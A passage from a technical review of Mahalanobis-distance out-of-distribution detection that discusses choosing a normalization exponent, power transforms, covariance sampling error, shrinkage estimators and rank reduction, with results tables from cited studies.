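The networks in the study are closely related. Excluding the pretrained-only ViT, the revised version's full results cover 21 networks, including six EVA02 variants, four augreg ViTs, four DeiT3 models and three that started from CLIP pretraining. If all 21 were independent, a correlation of 0.85 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.66 to 0.94. If each of the seven families counted as a single observation, the interval would be about 0.3 to 0.98.

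Janiak and colleagues compared more than a dozen measurements, many of them calculated for three covariance matrices, before focusing on this product. Because they chose it from so many candidates using about twenty networks, it probably looks like a stronger predictor than it would on new networks.

Network width may also explain part of the correlation. The slope measures the fall per eigenvalue, so it depends on the number of eigenvalues. If the variance falls by a factor of 100 from the first direction to the last, the slope is 0.012 for a small ViT with 384 feature dimensions, 0.006 for a base ViT with 768 and 0.0045 for a large one with 1,024. Larger ViTs often detect OOD images better for other reasons, and the product would then predict their results even if eigenvalue decay did not affect detection. Convolutional networks, which the study does not include, would be a more independent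 test.

### Choosing β without OOD images

The March 2026 revision of the paper, which is in the ICML 2026 programme, replaces the regression with a simpler rule. The rule is to compute $m|s|$ over a range of $\beta$ for each network and select an interior local maximum or minimum. This uses only ID features, so each network has one $\beta$ regardless of the OOD data.

The turning point is usually a maximum, but across networks a lower product goes with better detection. The correlation therefore does not justify the rule and may even seem to be evidence against it, so the rule has to be judged by its results. Those results are not completely independent of OOD data, because Janiak and colleagues identified the product by comparing ID measurements with OOD performance.

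| Detector and networks | $\beta=0$ | $\beta=1$ | $\beta$ from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, 12 networks | 37.2% | 36.0% | 35.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, 12 networks | 37.2% | 36.1% | 35.8% |
| Mahalanobis, 21 networks | 40.4% | 37.6% | 37.2% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, 21 networks | 38.3% | 37.5% | 37.3% |

The main comparison covers 12 networks, all trained directly or fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. With the standard distance, partial normalization gave a lower mean FPR95 than full normalization, 57.8% versus 59.0% on near-OOD images and 20.2% versus 20.6% on far-OOD images. The benefit is smaller than in the first version, but these figures are better evidence because they do not depend on a regression trained with OOD results.

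For the standard distance, the rule beat full normalization on 13 of the 21 networks, tied on two and did worse on six. The average gain came entirely from three networks, and on the other 18 the rule was slightly worse on average. Of the three, an EVA02 without fine-tuning went from 44.6% to 40.6%, the base augreg ViT from 38.7% to 35.8%, and the large augreg ViT from 28.2% to 25.3%.

The augreg results almost match those of the plain distance, so the rule helped there mainly by avoiding the damage from full normalization. It failed on the large EVA02, where its FPR95 was 40.2%, against 37.0% for the plain distance and 37.8% for full normalization. Choosing the better of $\beta=0$ and $\beta=1$ for each network with hindsight would give a mean FPR95 of 37.3% over the 21 networks, about the same as the rule.

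Janiak and colleagues state in their conference slides that the rule approaches the FPR95 of the best $\beta$. With the best values from the first version, the mean for these 21 networks would be 35.3%, so the rule achieves less than a fifth of the possible improvement over full normalization. This comparison is demanding because the best $\beta$ could differ between OOD sets, while the rule must use one value for all of them.

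### Power transforms of single coordinates

Radial scaling changes the length of the whole feature vector. A power transform instead changes each coordinate separately, usually to make a lopsided distribution more symmetric. The simplest family, Tukey's powers, replaces a positive value $x$ by $x^\lambda$, or by $\log x$ when $\lambda=0$. With $\lambda=0.5$, the values 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 become 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which removes their long right tail. The Box–Cox transform is almost the same:

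$$g_\lambda(x)=\begin{cases}(x^\lambda-1)/\lambda & \lambda\neq0,\\ \log x & \lambda=0.\end{cases}$$

For any $\lambda\neq0$, the Box-Cox transform differs from Tukey's only by a shift and a constant factor in each coordinate. Neither changes the Mahalanobis distance, so the two transforms give the same OOD scores.

Both have trouble with negative values. The Yeo–Johnson transform, as *On the Importance of Gaussianizing Representations* (2025) explains, covers the entire real line:

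$$h_\lambda(x)=\begin{cases}\big((x+1)^\lambda-1\big)/\lambda & x\ge0,\ \lambda\neq0,\\ \log(x+1) & x\ge0,\ \lambda=0,\\ -\big((1-x)^{2-\lambda}-1\big)/(2-\lambda) & x<0,\ \lambda\neq2,\\ -\log(1-x) & x<0,\ \lambda=2.\end{cases}$$

A common way to choose $\lambda$ is maximum likelihood, which finds the value that makes the transformed data fit a Gaussian best. Each coordinate can have its own $\lambda$.

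Unlike radial scaling, these transforms change a vector's direction. Radial scaling keeps the second coordinate of the feature vector $(1,9)$ nine times as large as the first for every $\beta$, but Tukey's transform with $\lambda=0.5$ turns the vector into $(1,3)$. This transform reduces differences in length but does not remove them. If one image's feature vector is 16 times as long as another's in the same direction, it is still four times as long after the square root. The two corrections therefore address different problems, and a detector could use both.

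Power transforms suit features with one long tail, such as the non-negative activations that Chapman and Farvardin described with gamma and Weibull distributions. They suit SwinV2-B features less well, because those have heavy tails on both sides, and $\lambda<1$ compresses the right tail but expands the left one (*Transforming variables to central normality*, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw, 2020). Activations that are often exactly zero are also difficult, because the transform maps every zero to the same value and leaves a spike in the distribution.

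A power transform works on one coordinate at a time, so it cannot repair a joint distribution like the one in the earlier coin-toss example, where each coordinate is already Gaussian. *A Note on Automatic Data Transformation* (2016) reports that transforming coordinates separately often improves the joint distribution too. Its example, a scatter plot of two hand-designed image features, is encouraging but provides little evidence about a layer with hundreds of learned features. Fitting $\lambda$ to all classes together is also risky, because the detector needs Gaussian features within each class.

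Transforming the data can even make outliers harder to find, because extreme values influence the choice of $\lambda$ and the fitted transform may then pull them closer to the rest. *Robust normality transformation and outlier detection in diverse distributions* (2025) also describes this problem. An OOD detector partly avoids it by fitting $\lambda$ only to ID training images, but unusual training images can still distort the fit. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw developed versions of the transform that fit the central part of the data and leave outliers extreme.

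There is little evidence from OOD detection itself. *An Open-Access Benchmark of Statistical and Machine-Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025) used Yeo–Johnson to make a skewed battery measurement more Gaussian before looking for anomalies, but that measurement was a single variable, not a deep feature vector. *COMBOOD* (2026) applies the same transform in an image OOD detector, but to extreme values from each layer instead of the penultimate features. FeCAM, a method for learning new classes over time, combines Tukey's transform with Mahalanobis distances, but uses them to classify images. The argument for transforming features before Mahalanobis OOD scoring therefore rests mainly on the shape of the features, and is strongest for networks with skewed, non-negative activations.

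## What too few samples do to the covariance estimate

Normalization and power transforms are meant to make the features fit the Gaussian model. Even perfectly Gaussian features with one shared covariance don't guarantee a good detector, because the covariance still has to be estimated from a limited number of training samples. For 768 features, the covariance matrix has 295,296 distinct entries. With too few samples, the estimate has no inverse, and with somewhat more, its inverse can still be far from the true covariance's inverse.

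### Directions with no estimated variance

Each training sample adds variance to the shared covariance only along its own residual, so $N$ samples cover at most $N$ directions. The residuals of each class also sum to zero, which removes one direction per class. If a class has two samples, for example, their residuals lie along the same line. The shared covariance of $C$ classes therefore has rank at most $N-C$. Belhumeur, Hespanha and Kriegman (1997), in *Eigenfaces vs. Fisherfaces*, encountered this limit in face recognition, where an image usually has far more pixels than the training set has images.

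Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) give an extreme example in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*. They use a language model with 768 features to detect requests that a chatbot has not learned to handle. With five examples for each of 12 request types, they have 60 samples and a covariance estimate of rank at most 48, so at least 720 of the 768 directions have zero estimated variance.

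For such a singular matrix, Lee and colleagues use the pseudoinverse, according to *Deep Residual Flow for Out of Distribution Detection* (2020). The distance then includes only the directions with positive eigenvalues:

$$D_c(z)=\sum_{j:\,\lambda_j>0}\frac{l_j^2}{\lambda_j}.$$

With a pseudoinverse, the weight of a direction rises from 1 to 100 to 10,000 as its eigenvalue falls from 1 to 0.01 to 0.0001, but drops to zero when the eigenvalue is exactly zero. An input can therefore differ from all the training samples by any amount along directions with a zero eigenvalue without increasing its distance. This is easy to overlook because standard software such as scikit-learn's *EmpiricalCovariance* stores a pseudoinverse by default.

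The remaining directions also get the wrong weights. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction. With 60 samples in 12 classes, the estimate puts nearly all the variance in 48 directions, which then have an average variance of about 13. Training samples have an average distance of 48 from their class means, but new ID samples average only about 5. A shift in a random direction has about 6% of its squared length in the 48 measured directions, so relative to the random variation in ID distances, it stands out about a quarter as much as it would with the true covariance.

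Real features have very unequal variances, so these numbers will not carry over directly. Hartlap, Simon and Schneider (2006, *Why your model parameter confidences might be too optimistic*) found in simulations that the error of the pseudoinverse depends strongly on the true covariance, and they advise against using it when the dimension exceeds $N-1$. A few samples may capture the directions of highest variance fairly well. But Kamoi and Kobayashi found that much of the detector's success comes from directions of low variance, which a small sample is likely to miss.

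To isolate the effect, Talur and colleagues kept the same network, trained on five examples per class, and changed only the data used to estimate the covariance. The AUROC was 85.0% with 60 samples and 98.9% with about 30,000. Most of the gain came within the first 400 samples, when the covariance matrix was still singular, so a detector can work well without a full-rank matrix.

### Estimates that are invertible but noisy

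When $N-C$ is at least $d$, the covariance estimate from Gaussian features is invertible. But it remains unstable unless $d$ is small compared with the number of samples, according to *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (2020).

Gavish, Talmon and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Recovery of Mahalanobis Distance in High Dimension*, use random matrix theory to describe the errors. If the true variance is 1 in every direction and both $d$ and the number of samples $n$ are large, the estimated eigenvalues spread between

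$$\left(1-\sqrt{d/n}\right)^2\quad\text{and}\quad\left(1+\sqrt{d/n}\right)^2 .$$

When the true covariance is the identity, $d=768$ and $n=1000$, the eigenvalues of the sample covariance range from about 0.015 to 3.5. The smallest eigenvalue belongs to the direction in which these samples vary least, and in 768 dimensions there are always some directions in which they happen to vary very little. After inversion, the weights range from about 0.28 to 65, although every direction should have a weight of 1.

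The estimated directions can also be wrong. If one direction has three times the variance of each of the others, the closest estimated eigenvector is about 40 degrees from it. If it has less than about 1.9 times that variance, the formula of Gavish and colleagues implies that no single estimated eigenvector points towards it.

#### How much the distances grow

Errors in the variance do not cancel after inversion. If an estimate of a true variance of 1 is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, it is correct on average. Its inverse is either 2 or 0.67, which averages 1.33. For $n$ independent Gaussian samples with a known mean, Hartlap and colleagues give the average inverse as

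$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat\Sigma^{-1}\big]=\frac{n}{n-d-1}\,\Sigma^{-1},\qquad n>d+1 .$$

A new ID sample is independent of the training samples, so its expected distance from the class mean is

$$\mathbb{E}[D]=\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma\,\mathbb{E}[\hat\Sigma^{-1}]\big)=\frac{d\,n}{n-d-1}.$$

With $d=768$ and $n=1000$, the squared Mahalanobis distances of new ID samples average about 3,325, with a standard deviation of about 350. Those of the training samples average exactly 768, and none can exceed 1,000, because a training sample far out in some direction also raises the estimated variance there. A threshold based on the training distances would therefore reject practically all new ID samples.

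When the class means are also estimated from the data, $n$ is roughly $N-C$, and errors in the means slightly increase the distances. The table shows the inflation factor $n/(n-d-1)$ for several cases.

| Covariance estimate | Dimensions | Samples | Inflation factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 768 | 1,000 | 4.3 |
| ImageNet, shared | 1,024 | 1.28 million | 1.001 |
| ImageNet, one class | 1,024 | 1,280 | 5.0 |
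| CIFAR-10, shared | 2,048 | 50,000 | 1.04 |
| CIFAR-10, one class | 2,048 | 5,000 | 1.7 |

Sampling error is therefore negligible for the shared covariance on ImageNet, and it can't explain the poor results of SwinV2-B. It becomes severe if each ImageNet class gets its own covariance. Keeping the factor below 1.1 takes about 11 samples per dimension, or roughly 8,500 samples for 768 features. Sharing one matrix helps because it multiplies the number of samples by the number of classes, as *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) points out.

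### Why a held-out threshold is only a partial remedy

A simple way to restore the ID acceptance rate is to set the threshold using ID samples that were not used to fit the detector. Their distances are inflated just like those of future inputs. In the example with $d=768$ and $n=1000$, this would raise the threshold from below 1,000 to about 3,940, and the detector would accept 95% of new ID inputs.

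Hartlap and colleagues' correction, which multiplies the inverse covariance by $(n-d-1)/n$, also removes the average inflation. But it multiplies every distance by the same number, so the order of the inputs doesn't change. With either remedy, the detector still gives far too much weight to some directions and too little to others, which adds random variation to the scores.

Suppose that the standard deviation is 1 in every direction, and that OOD inputs have the same covariance as ID inputs but a mean 10 units away. With the true covariance, the shift adds 100 to the average distance, and the ID distances have a standard deviation of 39. With a covariance estimated from 1,000 samples, the shift adds about 433, but the standard deviation of the ID distances rises to about 350. The shift therefore falls from about 2.6 standard deviations to about 1.2. The FPR95 rises from about 22% to about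 70%, and the AUROC falls from about 96% to 79%.

The general factor for this loss is about $\sqrt{1-d/n}$, which approaches zero as the dimension approaches the number of samples. The same problem affects Hotelling's test, which uses a Mahalanobis distance to decide whether two groups have different means. The test has the correct false-alarm rate for Gaussian data, but it loses power to detect a difference. According to *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing under Mean-difference Alternatives* (2014), Bai and Saranadasa showed in 1996 that the test performs poorly when $d/n$ is close to 1, and proposed one that does not use the inverse covariance.

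More features can therefore make detection worse. According to the power formula in *Testing the equality of multivariate means when p>n* (2019), Hotelling's test has the most power with half as many dimensions as samples, if every dimension adds the same amount of signal. With 1,000 samples, 500 such features would be better than 768.

### Simulations with known Gaussian data

Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, tested these effects with simulated data. They drew equal numbers of training and test samples from a standard Gaussian and fitted the detector to the training samples. With 5,000 training samples, the gap between training and test distances grew with the dimension. A robust covariance estimator, designed to resist outliers, made the gap larger even with more than five samples per dimension.

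They concluded that, in 2,000 dimensions, the detector could recognise an OOD input only if its unsquared distance exceeded 62 with 5,000 training samples, or 50 with 20,000. By the inflation formula, the average distance for new ID samples is about 58 and 47 respectively, so both limits lie at the upper edge of the ID distances. With a perfectly known covariance, that edge would be at about 47.

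They also shifted the mean of the OOD data by 8 units and measured the difference in average distance between OOD and ID test samples, divided by its standard error. This ratio was 39 with 5,000 training samples and 154 with 50,000. They say the detector could not distinguish the two groups with 5,000 samples, and they attribute the increase to the better covariance estimate.

Most of the increase comes from the larger test set, which grew tenfold along with the training set and by itself makes this statistic about three times as large. If the distances are roughly normal, the two results correspond to AUROCs of about 71% and 75%. Even the true covariance would give only about 76%, because a shift of 8 is small compared with the random variation in 2,000 dimensions. With a shift of 32, the OOD samples were clearly separate despite the errors in the covariance estimate.

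Sampling error reduced detection performance much more when the number of samples was close to the dimension. With 2,000 dimensions and two classes of 1,000 training samples each, the AUROC of the shared-covariance Mahalanobis detector fell to about 50%. The local outlier factor, which compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours, stayed above 80%. With 10,000 samples per class, the Mahalanobis detector came close to the local outlier factor.

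A difference in correlations can be much easier to detect than a shift. With 20,000 training samples, Maciejewski and colleagues gave 1,000 of the ID features a pairwise correlation of 0.5 but left the OOD features uncorrelated. The statistic rose from 95 to 1,278 for the same shift of 8, because correlated features vary little in some directions and the OOD samples vary more there.

### Shared, class-specific and diagonal covariances on CIFAR-10

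Maciejewski and colleagues then compared four distances on a ResNet-101 with 2,048 features, trained on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. One used the shared covariance, and another used a full covariance for each class. A third, the diagonal version, kept only each feature's variance within each class. The fourth, Euclidean distance, ignored variances. The table gives the AUROC for each.

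| OOD set | Shared | Class-specific | Diagonal | Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 100.0% | 100.0% | 94.6% | 98.8% |
| SVHN | 91.1% | 89.3% | 86.6% | 93.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.2% | 85.9% | 86.3% | 87.4% |

The class-specific covariances had much more sampling error, as the formula predicts. The standardised gap between training and test distances averaged 40.1 for these and 8.8 for the shared covariance. The gap was 8.9 for the Euclidean distance, which uses no covariance, so part of it arises because the network was fitted to the training images. This is another reason to set the threshold on held-out data.

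Sampling error does not explain which detector did best. On CIFAR-100, the shared covariance had the lowest AUROC, although its inflation factor is only 1.04. The class-specific version scored almost 8 points higher with a factor of 1.7, which suggests that using one covariance for all classes did more harm there than the extra noise. On SVHN, the shared version did slightly better.

The ranking changed again with a DenseNet-169 trained on CIFAR-100. The network has 1,664 features, but CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, so every class covariance is singular. The class-specific detector still had a higher AUROC than the shared one with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set (69.4% against 65.7%) and nearly matched it on SVHN. Maciejewski and colleagues conclude that none of the distances is best in general, which is fair given how much the results differed between the two networks.

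### A diagonal covariance as a fallback

The diagonal version remains attractive when samples are scarce because it needs only $d$ variances instead of a full matrix. It is also invertible as long as every feature varies in the training data. With 48 degrees of freedom, each estimated variance of a Gaussian feature has a typical error of about 20%, regardless of the number of other features.

With a diagonal covariance, the detector can no longer recognise unusual combinations of ordinary values. If two features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9, the points $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ have squared Mahalanobis distances of about 1.05 and 20 under the full covariance. The second point is far more unusual because the features normally rise and fall together. Under the diagonal covariance, both points have a squared distance of 2.

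Talur and colleagues' results show when this trade is worthwhile. With 15 to 60 training samples, a diagonal covariance raised the AUROC from 71–85% to 90–95% on three sets of chatbot requests. On CLINC150, which has 150 request types, it made almost no difference with 750 samples (94.4% against 94.3%) and was slightly worse than the full covariance with 1,500 (95.7% against 96.1%).

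## Shrinkage, rank reduction and robust covariance estimates

A diagonal covariance is stable because it ignores every correlation between features. Shrinkage gives up less information. It averages the sample covariance $S$ with a matrix that has the same total variance, spread evenly over all directions:

$$\hat\Sigma_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,S+\alpha\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}\,S}{d}\,I .$$

The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the amount of shrinkage. Every eigenvalue moves the same fraction of the way towards the average eigenvalue, and the eigenvectors stay as they are. If $S$ has eigenvalues 4, 1 and 0, their average is 1.67. With $\alpha=0.1$ they become

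$$0.9\cdot4+0.17\approx3.77,\qquad 0.9\cdot1+0.17\approx1.07,\qquad 0.9\cdot0+0.17\approx0.17 .$$

The matrix now has an inverse. The third direction, which would have zero weight under a pseudoinverse, gets a weight of 6, compared with 0.27 and 0.94 for the other two.

No direction can get more than $1/\alpha$ times the weight of a direction with average variance, so an eigenvalue that is tiny by chance can no longer dominate the score. In the earlier example with 768 features and 1,000 samples, the weights ranged from 0.28 to 65, although all should have been 1. With $\alpha=0.1$, they range from about 0.31 to 8.8.

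Shrinkage does not correct the estimated directions, because it keeps the eigenvectors of $S$. It also makes the distance depend on the scale of each feature, unlike the plain Mahalanobis distance. Suppose that one of 768 coordinates has a variance of 100,000 and the others have variances around 1, as can happen with the outlier coordinates of language models. The average variance is then about 131. Shrinkage with $\alpha=0.1$ raises variances of 0.1 and 10 to about 13 and 22, so the detector gives similar weights to two directions whose variances originally differed by a factor of 100.

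### Choosing the amount of shrinkage

Ledoit and Wolf (2004), in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*, choose $\alpha$ to minimize the expected squared error of the covariance matrix, summed over its entries. To see what this involves, let $\bar\lambda=\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/d$ be the true average variance and treat the target $\bar\lambda I$ as known. The sample covariance is correct on average, so the cross term in the squared error vanishes:

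$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat\Sigma_\alpha-\Sigma\|^2=(1-\alpha)^2\,\mathbb{E}\|S-\Sigma\|^2+\alpha^2\,\|\bar\lambda I-\Sigma\|^2 .$$

The first term is the sampling noise that remains, and the second is the bias that the target introduces. Their sum is smallest at

$$\alpha^*=\frac{\mathbb{E}\|S-\Sigma\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|S-\Sigma\|^2+\|\bar\lambda I-\Sigma\|^2}.$$

Noisy estimates therefore call for more shrinkage, and very unequal variances call for less.

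This formula contains the unknown $\Sigma$, so Ledoit and Wolf estimate its two parts from the data. With $x_i$ for the centred features, their coefficient is

$$\hat\alpha_{\mathrm{LW}}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|x_ix_i^\top-S\|^2}{n^2\left[\mathrm{tr}(S^2)-\mathrm{tr}(S)^2/d\right]},$$

with a cap at 1. The numerator measures how much the samples disagree about the covariance, and the denominator measures how far $S$ is from the target. The coefficient approaches the best value as $n$ and $d$ grow together, and it does not require Gaussian data.

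Chen, Wiesel and colleagues (2009), in *Shrinkage Algorithms for MMSE Covariance Estimation*, designed oracle-approximating shrinkage (OAS) for very small samples. Under the assumption that the data are Gaussian, they write the best $\alpha$ as an explicit function of $\Sigma$. They then insert a first estimate of $\Sigma$, compute $\alpha$, use it to improve the estimate, and repeat. The repetition converges to a closed formula:

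$$\hat\alpha_{\mathrm{OAS}}=\min\!\left(1,\;\frac{(1-2/d)\,\mathrm{tr}(S^2)+\mathrm{tr}(S)^2}{(n+1-2/d)\left[\mathrm{tr}(S^2)-\mathrm{tr}(S)^2/d\right]}\right).$$

With a single sample, $x_1x_1^\top$ equals $S$, so the Ledoit–Wolf numerator is zero and the method doesn't shrink at all, while the OAS formula gives $\alpha=1$. The OAS result is more sensible because one sample gives almost no information about the shape of a distribution.

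#### Heavy tails

The Gaussian assumption behind OAS matters for deep features because heavy tails make the sample covariance noisier than the formula assumes, so OAS shrinks too little. In *Extending the Oracle Approximating Shrinkage to General Distributions*, Lewis (2026) simulated 120-dimensional data and measured each estimate's error relative to the size of the true covariance. With 30 Gaussian samples, OAS and Ledoit–Wolf both had an error of 0.59. With 30 samples from a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, the error was 1.19 for OAS and 0.63 for Ledoit–Wolf.

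Lewis corrects OAS with the quantity $\mathrm{Var}(\|x\|^2)-2\,\mathrm{tr}(S^2)$, which is the variance of the squared norms minus the variance that a Gaussian with covariance $S$ would produce. Müller and Hein used nearly the same comparison to check deep features. The correction lowered the error to 0.64, about the same as Ledoit–Wolf, so a detector can use Ledoit–Wolf instead.

The correction also requires finite fourth moments. In Avidan and colleagues' fit for a ViT-B/16, the density falls roughly as the distance to the power $-4.1$. If the true tail continued to fall at that rate, the fourth moment would be infinite, and so would the expected squared error that all of these methods are designed to minimize.

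#### Covariance error and detection

The $\alpha$ that minimizes the squared error of the covariance estimate can be a poor choice for detection, because squared error depends mostly on the large eigenvalues, whereas the Mahalanobis distance gives the most weight to the small ones. For example, estimating a variance of 100 as 90 produces a squared error of 100 but raises that direction's weight by only 11%, while estimating a variance of 0.01 as 0.1 produces a squared error of only 0.008 but lowers the weight tenfold.

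For example, suppose that 384 of 768 directions have variance 1.99 and the other 384 have variance 0.01, with 100,000 Gaussian samples. Sampling error then raises the average distance by less than 1%. The $\alpha$ that minimizes squared error is also small, about 0.008, but it raises the lower variances from 0.01 to about 0.018 and nearly halves the weight of those directions. Relative to the spread of ID distances, an OOD shift in those directions then raises the distance about 31% less than it would without shrinkage, and a shift in the other directions raises it about 23% more.

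The best $\alpha$ for detection therefore depends on where OOD inputs differ from the training data, which the training data alone cannot reveal.

### Few-shot detection of unknown requests

Talur and colleagues provide the most direct test of shrinkage for OOD detection. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 768-feature language model, on only five or ten examples of each type of chatbot request, and repeated every experiment 20 times with new training examples.

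Their comparison of covariances estimated from 60 and about 30,000 examples separates two effects of scarce data, a poorly trained network and a poorly estimated covariance. On ROSTD, a set with 12 request types, estimating the covariance from the larger sample lowered the FPR95 of the five-example network from 75.4% to 4.9%. Its AUROC reached 98.9%, close to the 99.8% that Podolskiy and colleagues reported for a network trained on the full dataset. Almost all of the loss in performance therefore came from the covariance estimate, and the network's features were good enough to tell known and unknown requests apart.

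The 30,000 examples would not be available in practice, so Talur and colleagues compared four ways of estimating the covariance from the few-shot examples alone. One used the sample covariance with a pseudoinverse, and another kept only the diagonal of the sample covariance. The other two used shrinkage, one with $\alpha$ fixed at 0.1 and the other with $\alpha$ chosen by the Ledoit–Wolf formula. The table lists the AUROC for each method and for the energy score, which is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the class scores.

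| Dataset | Samples | Pseudoinverse | Diagonal | Shrinkage, $\alpha=0.1$ | Ledoit–Wolf | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, 3 broad types | 15 | 71.4% | 94.8% | 94.9% | 94.9% | 93.4% |
| SNIPS, 5 types | 25 | 76.6% | 90.5% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 88.9% |
| ROSTD, 3 broad types | 30 | 87.2% | 96.0% | 96.5% | 96.5% | 95.4% |
| SNIPS, 5 types | 50 | 85.3% | 90.6% | 90.7% | 90.7% | 89.8% |
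| ROSTD, 12 types | 60 | 85.1% | 93.9% | 94.4% | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| ROSTD, 12 types | 120 | 94.4% | 96.8% | 97.4% | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| CLINC150, 150 types | 750 | 94.3% | 94.4% | 94.8% | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| CLINC150, 150 types | 1,500 | 96.1% | 95.7% | 96.1% | 96.0% | 96.0% |

Talur and colleagues randomly chose five of the seven SNIPS request types as ID and used the other two as OOD. The broad version of ROSTD merges its request types into three classes and keeps the same OOD requests.

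Shrinkage helped most with the fewest samples. With 15 samples, the share of known requests that the detector had to reject to catch 95% of unknown ones fell from 66% to 16%. With 1,500 samples, about twice the number of features, shrinkage made no difference. Talur and colleagues saw the same pattern within CLINC150, where shrinkage helped a lot with a handful of request types but stopped helping as they added more.

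Shrinkage recovered about two thirds of the loss on the 12-type version of ROSTD, but its AUROC of 94.4% was still well below the 98.9% reached with 30,000 covariance samples. Shrinkage gave the Mahalanobis detector a small lead over the energy score on ROSTD and SNIPS, but the energy score was slightly better on CLINC150 with five examples per type.

The Ledoit–Wolf formula was no better than a fixed $\alpha$ of 0.1. A likely reason is that $\alpha$ hardly affects the ranking when samples are this scarce. Fifteen samples in three classes vary in at most 12 directions around their class means, so these directions have on average 64 times the mean variance. Shrinkage with $\alpha=0.1$ lowers this to about 58 times the mean variance and gives the other 756 directions, in which the samples don't vary, 0.1 times the mean variance. The score is then almost entirely the squared distance in those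 756 directions, divided by $\alpha$ times the mean variance, so changing $\alpha$ multiplies nearly every score by the same number.

This also explains how shrinkage can improve so much on the pseudoinverse. The shrunk covariance relies almost completely on directions that the samples never covered, which the pseudoinverse ignores. The diagonal covariance also gives weight to those directions, and it came within 0.6 points of shrinkage in every test. Most of the benefit seems to come from including those directions, and little of it from a better estimate of the correlations.

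(The formula that Talur and colleagues print subtracts the overall mean and not the class means. If their code does the same, the covariance also contains the differences between classes, and 15 samples cover up to 14 directions. The argument stays the same.)

### An earlier use in image inspection

Rippel, Mertens and Merhof already used Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage in *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (2020), where they looked for defects in MVTec AD, a set of photographs of industrial products and materials in 15 categories. For each category, they fitted one Gaussian to the features of defect-free photographs. The features came from EfficientNet-B4 trained on ImageNet, which they used without fine-tuning.

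With features from the seventh of the network's nine stages, the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 96.7% using the full covariance, compared with 85.1% using a diagonal covariance and 82.9% for Euclidean distance. Correlations between features therefore mattered much more than in the chatbot experiments, perhaps because a small defect changes the usual combination of features more than it changes any single feature.

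The study does not show how much of this success came from shrinkage, because it compares the shrunk covariance only with simpler ones. *Data Invariants to Understand Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) revisits the same detector and reports that shrinkage had little effect on its overall performance. Shrinkage guarantees an invertible covariance matrix with little computation, but large gains like those on ROSTD do not occur on every small dataset.

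### Deleting directions of low variance

Rank reduction addresses the same unstable eigenvalues by removing them. It keeps the $k$ directions with the largest variance and gives every other direction a weight of zero:

$$D_c(z)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{l_j^2}{\lambda_j}.$$

The pseudoinverse removes only directions with zero variance, whereas rank reduction also removes directions with a small but positive variance.

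Shrinkage reduces the contribution of a deviation in such a direction, while rank reduction can remove it entirely. If the true variances are 4, 1 and 0.01, a point 1 unit from the class mean along the third direction is ten standard deviations away, and its exact squared distance is 100. Shrinkage with $\alpha=0.1$ lowers this to 5.7, just below the 95% threshold of about 6, so the detector accepts the point. It rejects a point twice as far out, which scores 23. After rank reduction to two directions, the distance is zero however far the point moves along the third.

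#### ReMaD

Bolluyt and Comaniciu (2026), in *ReMaD*, apply rank reduction to large pretrained image models not trained on the ID classes. They argue that a particular dataset uses only part of such a model's feature space and the plain Mahalanobis distance amplifies noise in the unused part.

The method computes the class means and shared covariance as usual, then keeps enough directions to account for 99% of the variance, or only 95% if the eigenvalues fall slowly. The fall counts as slow if the last eigenvalue within the first 95% of the variance exceeds 1% of the largest one. For example, eigenvalues of 10, 5, 3, 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 add up to 20, and the first four account for 95%. The fourth is 10% of the largest, so the method keeps only those four directions. The rule avoids a separate search for each dataset, though the 99%, 95% and 1% thresholds are still choices.

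Bolluyt and Comaniciu tested three CLIP-type models, which learn from images paired with text. They used CIFAR, ImageNet and MIDOG, a set of microscope images of breast cancer tissue. The table gives the AUROC of the plain Mahalanobis distance and of ReMaD, averaged over the three models.

| ID data | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 69.5% → 71.8% | 81.9% → 87.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.2% → 92.8% | 99.5% → 99.7% |
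| CIFAR-100 | 85.6% → 86.3% | 97.8% → 97.9% |
| MIDOG | 85.6% → 86.2% | 99.8% → 99.9% |

ReMaD had a higher AUROC than the plain distance in 22 of the 24 comparisons, but most of the gains were below one point. The gain was substantial only on ImageNet's far-OOD images.

Sampling error can't explain that improvement. The models have at most 768 features and ImageNet has 1.28 million training images, so even the small eigenvalues should be accurate. The deleted directions must have been unhelpful for other reasons, such as heavy tails or differences in spread between classes. Bolluyt and Comaniciu leave few-shot data, where rank reduction would also remove sampling noise, to future work. They compared ReMaD only with the plain Mahalanobis distance and Euclidean distance, so it is unclear whether it would beat shrinkage or Mahalanobis++.

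#### When the deleted directions carry the signal

Rippel and colleagues found the opposite on MVTec AD. They fitted the detector to the directions with the largest variance and, separately, to those with the smallest, and measured the AUROC for each.

| Directions kept | Seventh stage | Sum over all nine stages |
|---|---|---|
| All | 96.7% | 94.8% |
| Largest, 99% of the variance | 93.4% | 89.6% |
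| Largest, 95% of the variance | 87.1% | 82.2% |
| Smallest, 1% of the variance | 96.1% | 95.6% |
| Smallest, 0.1% of the variance | 94.5% | 95.5% |
| Smallest, 0.01% of the variance | 89.6% | 94.0% |

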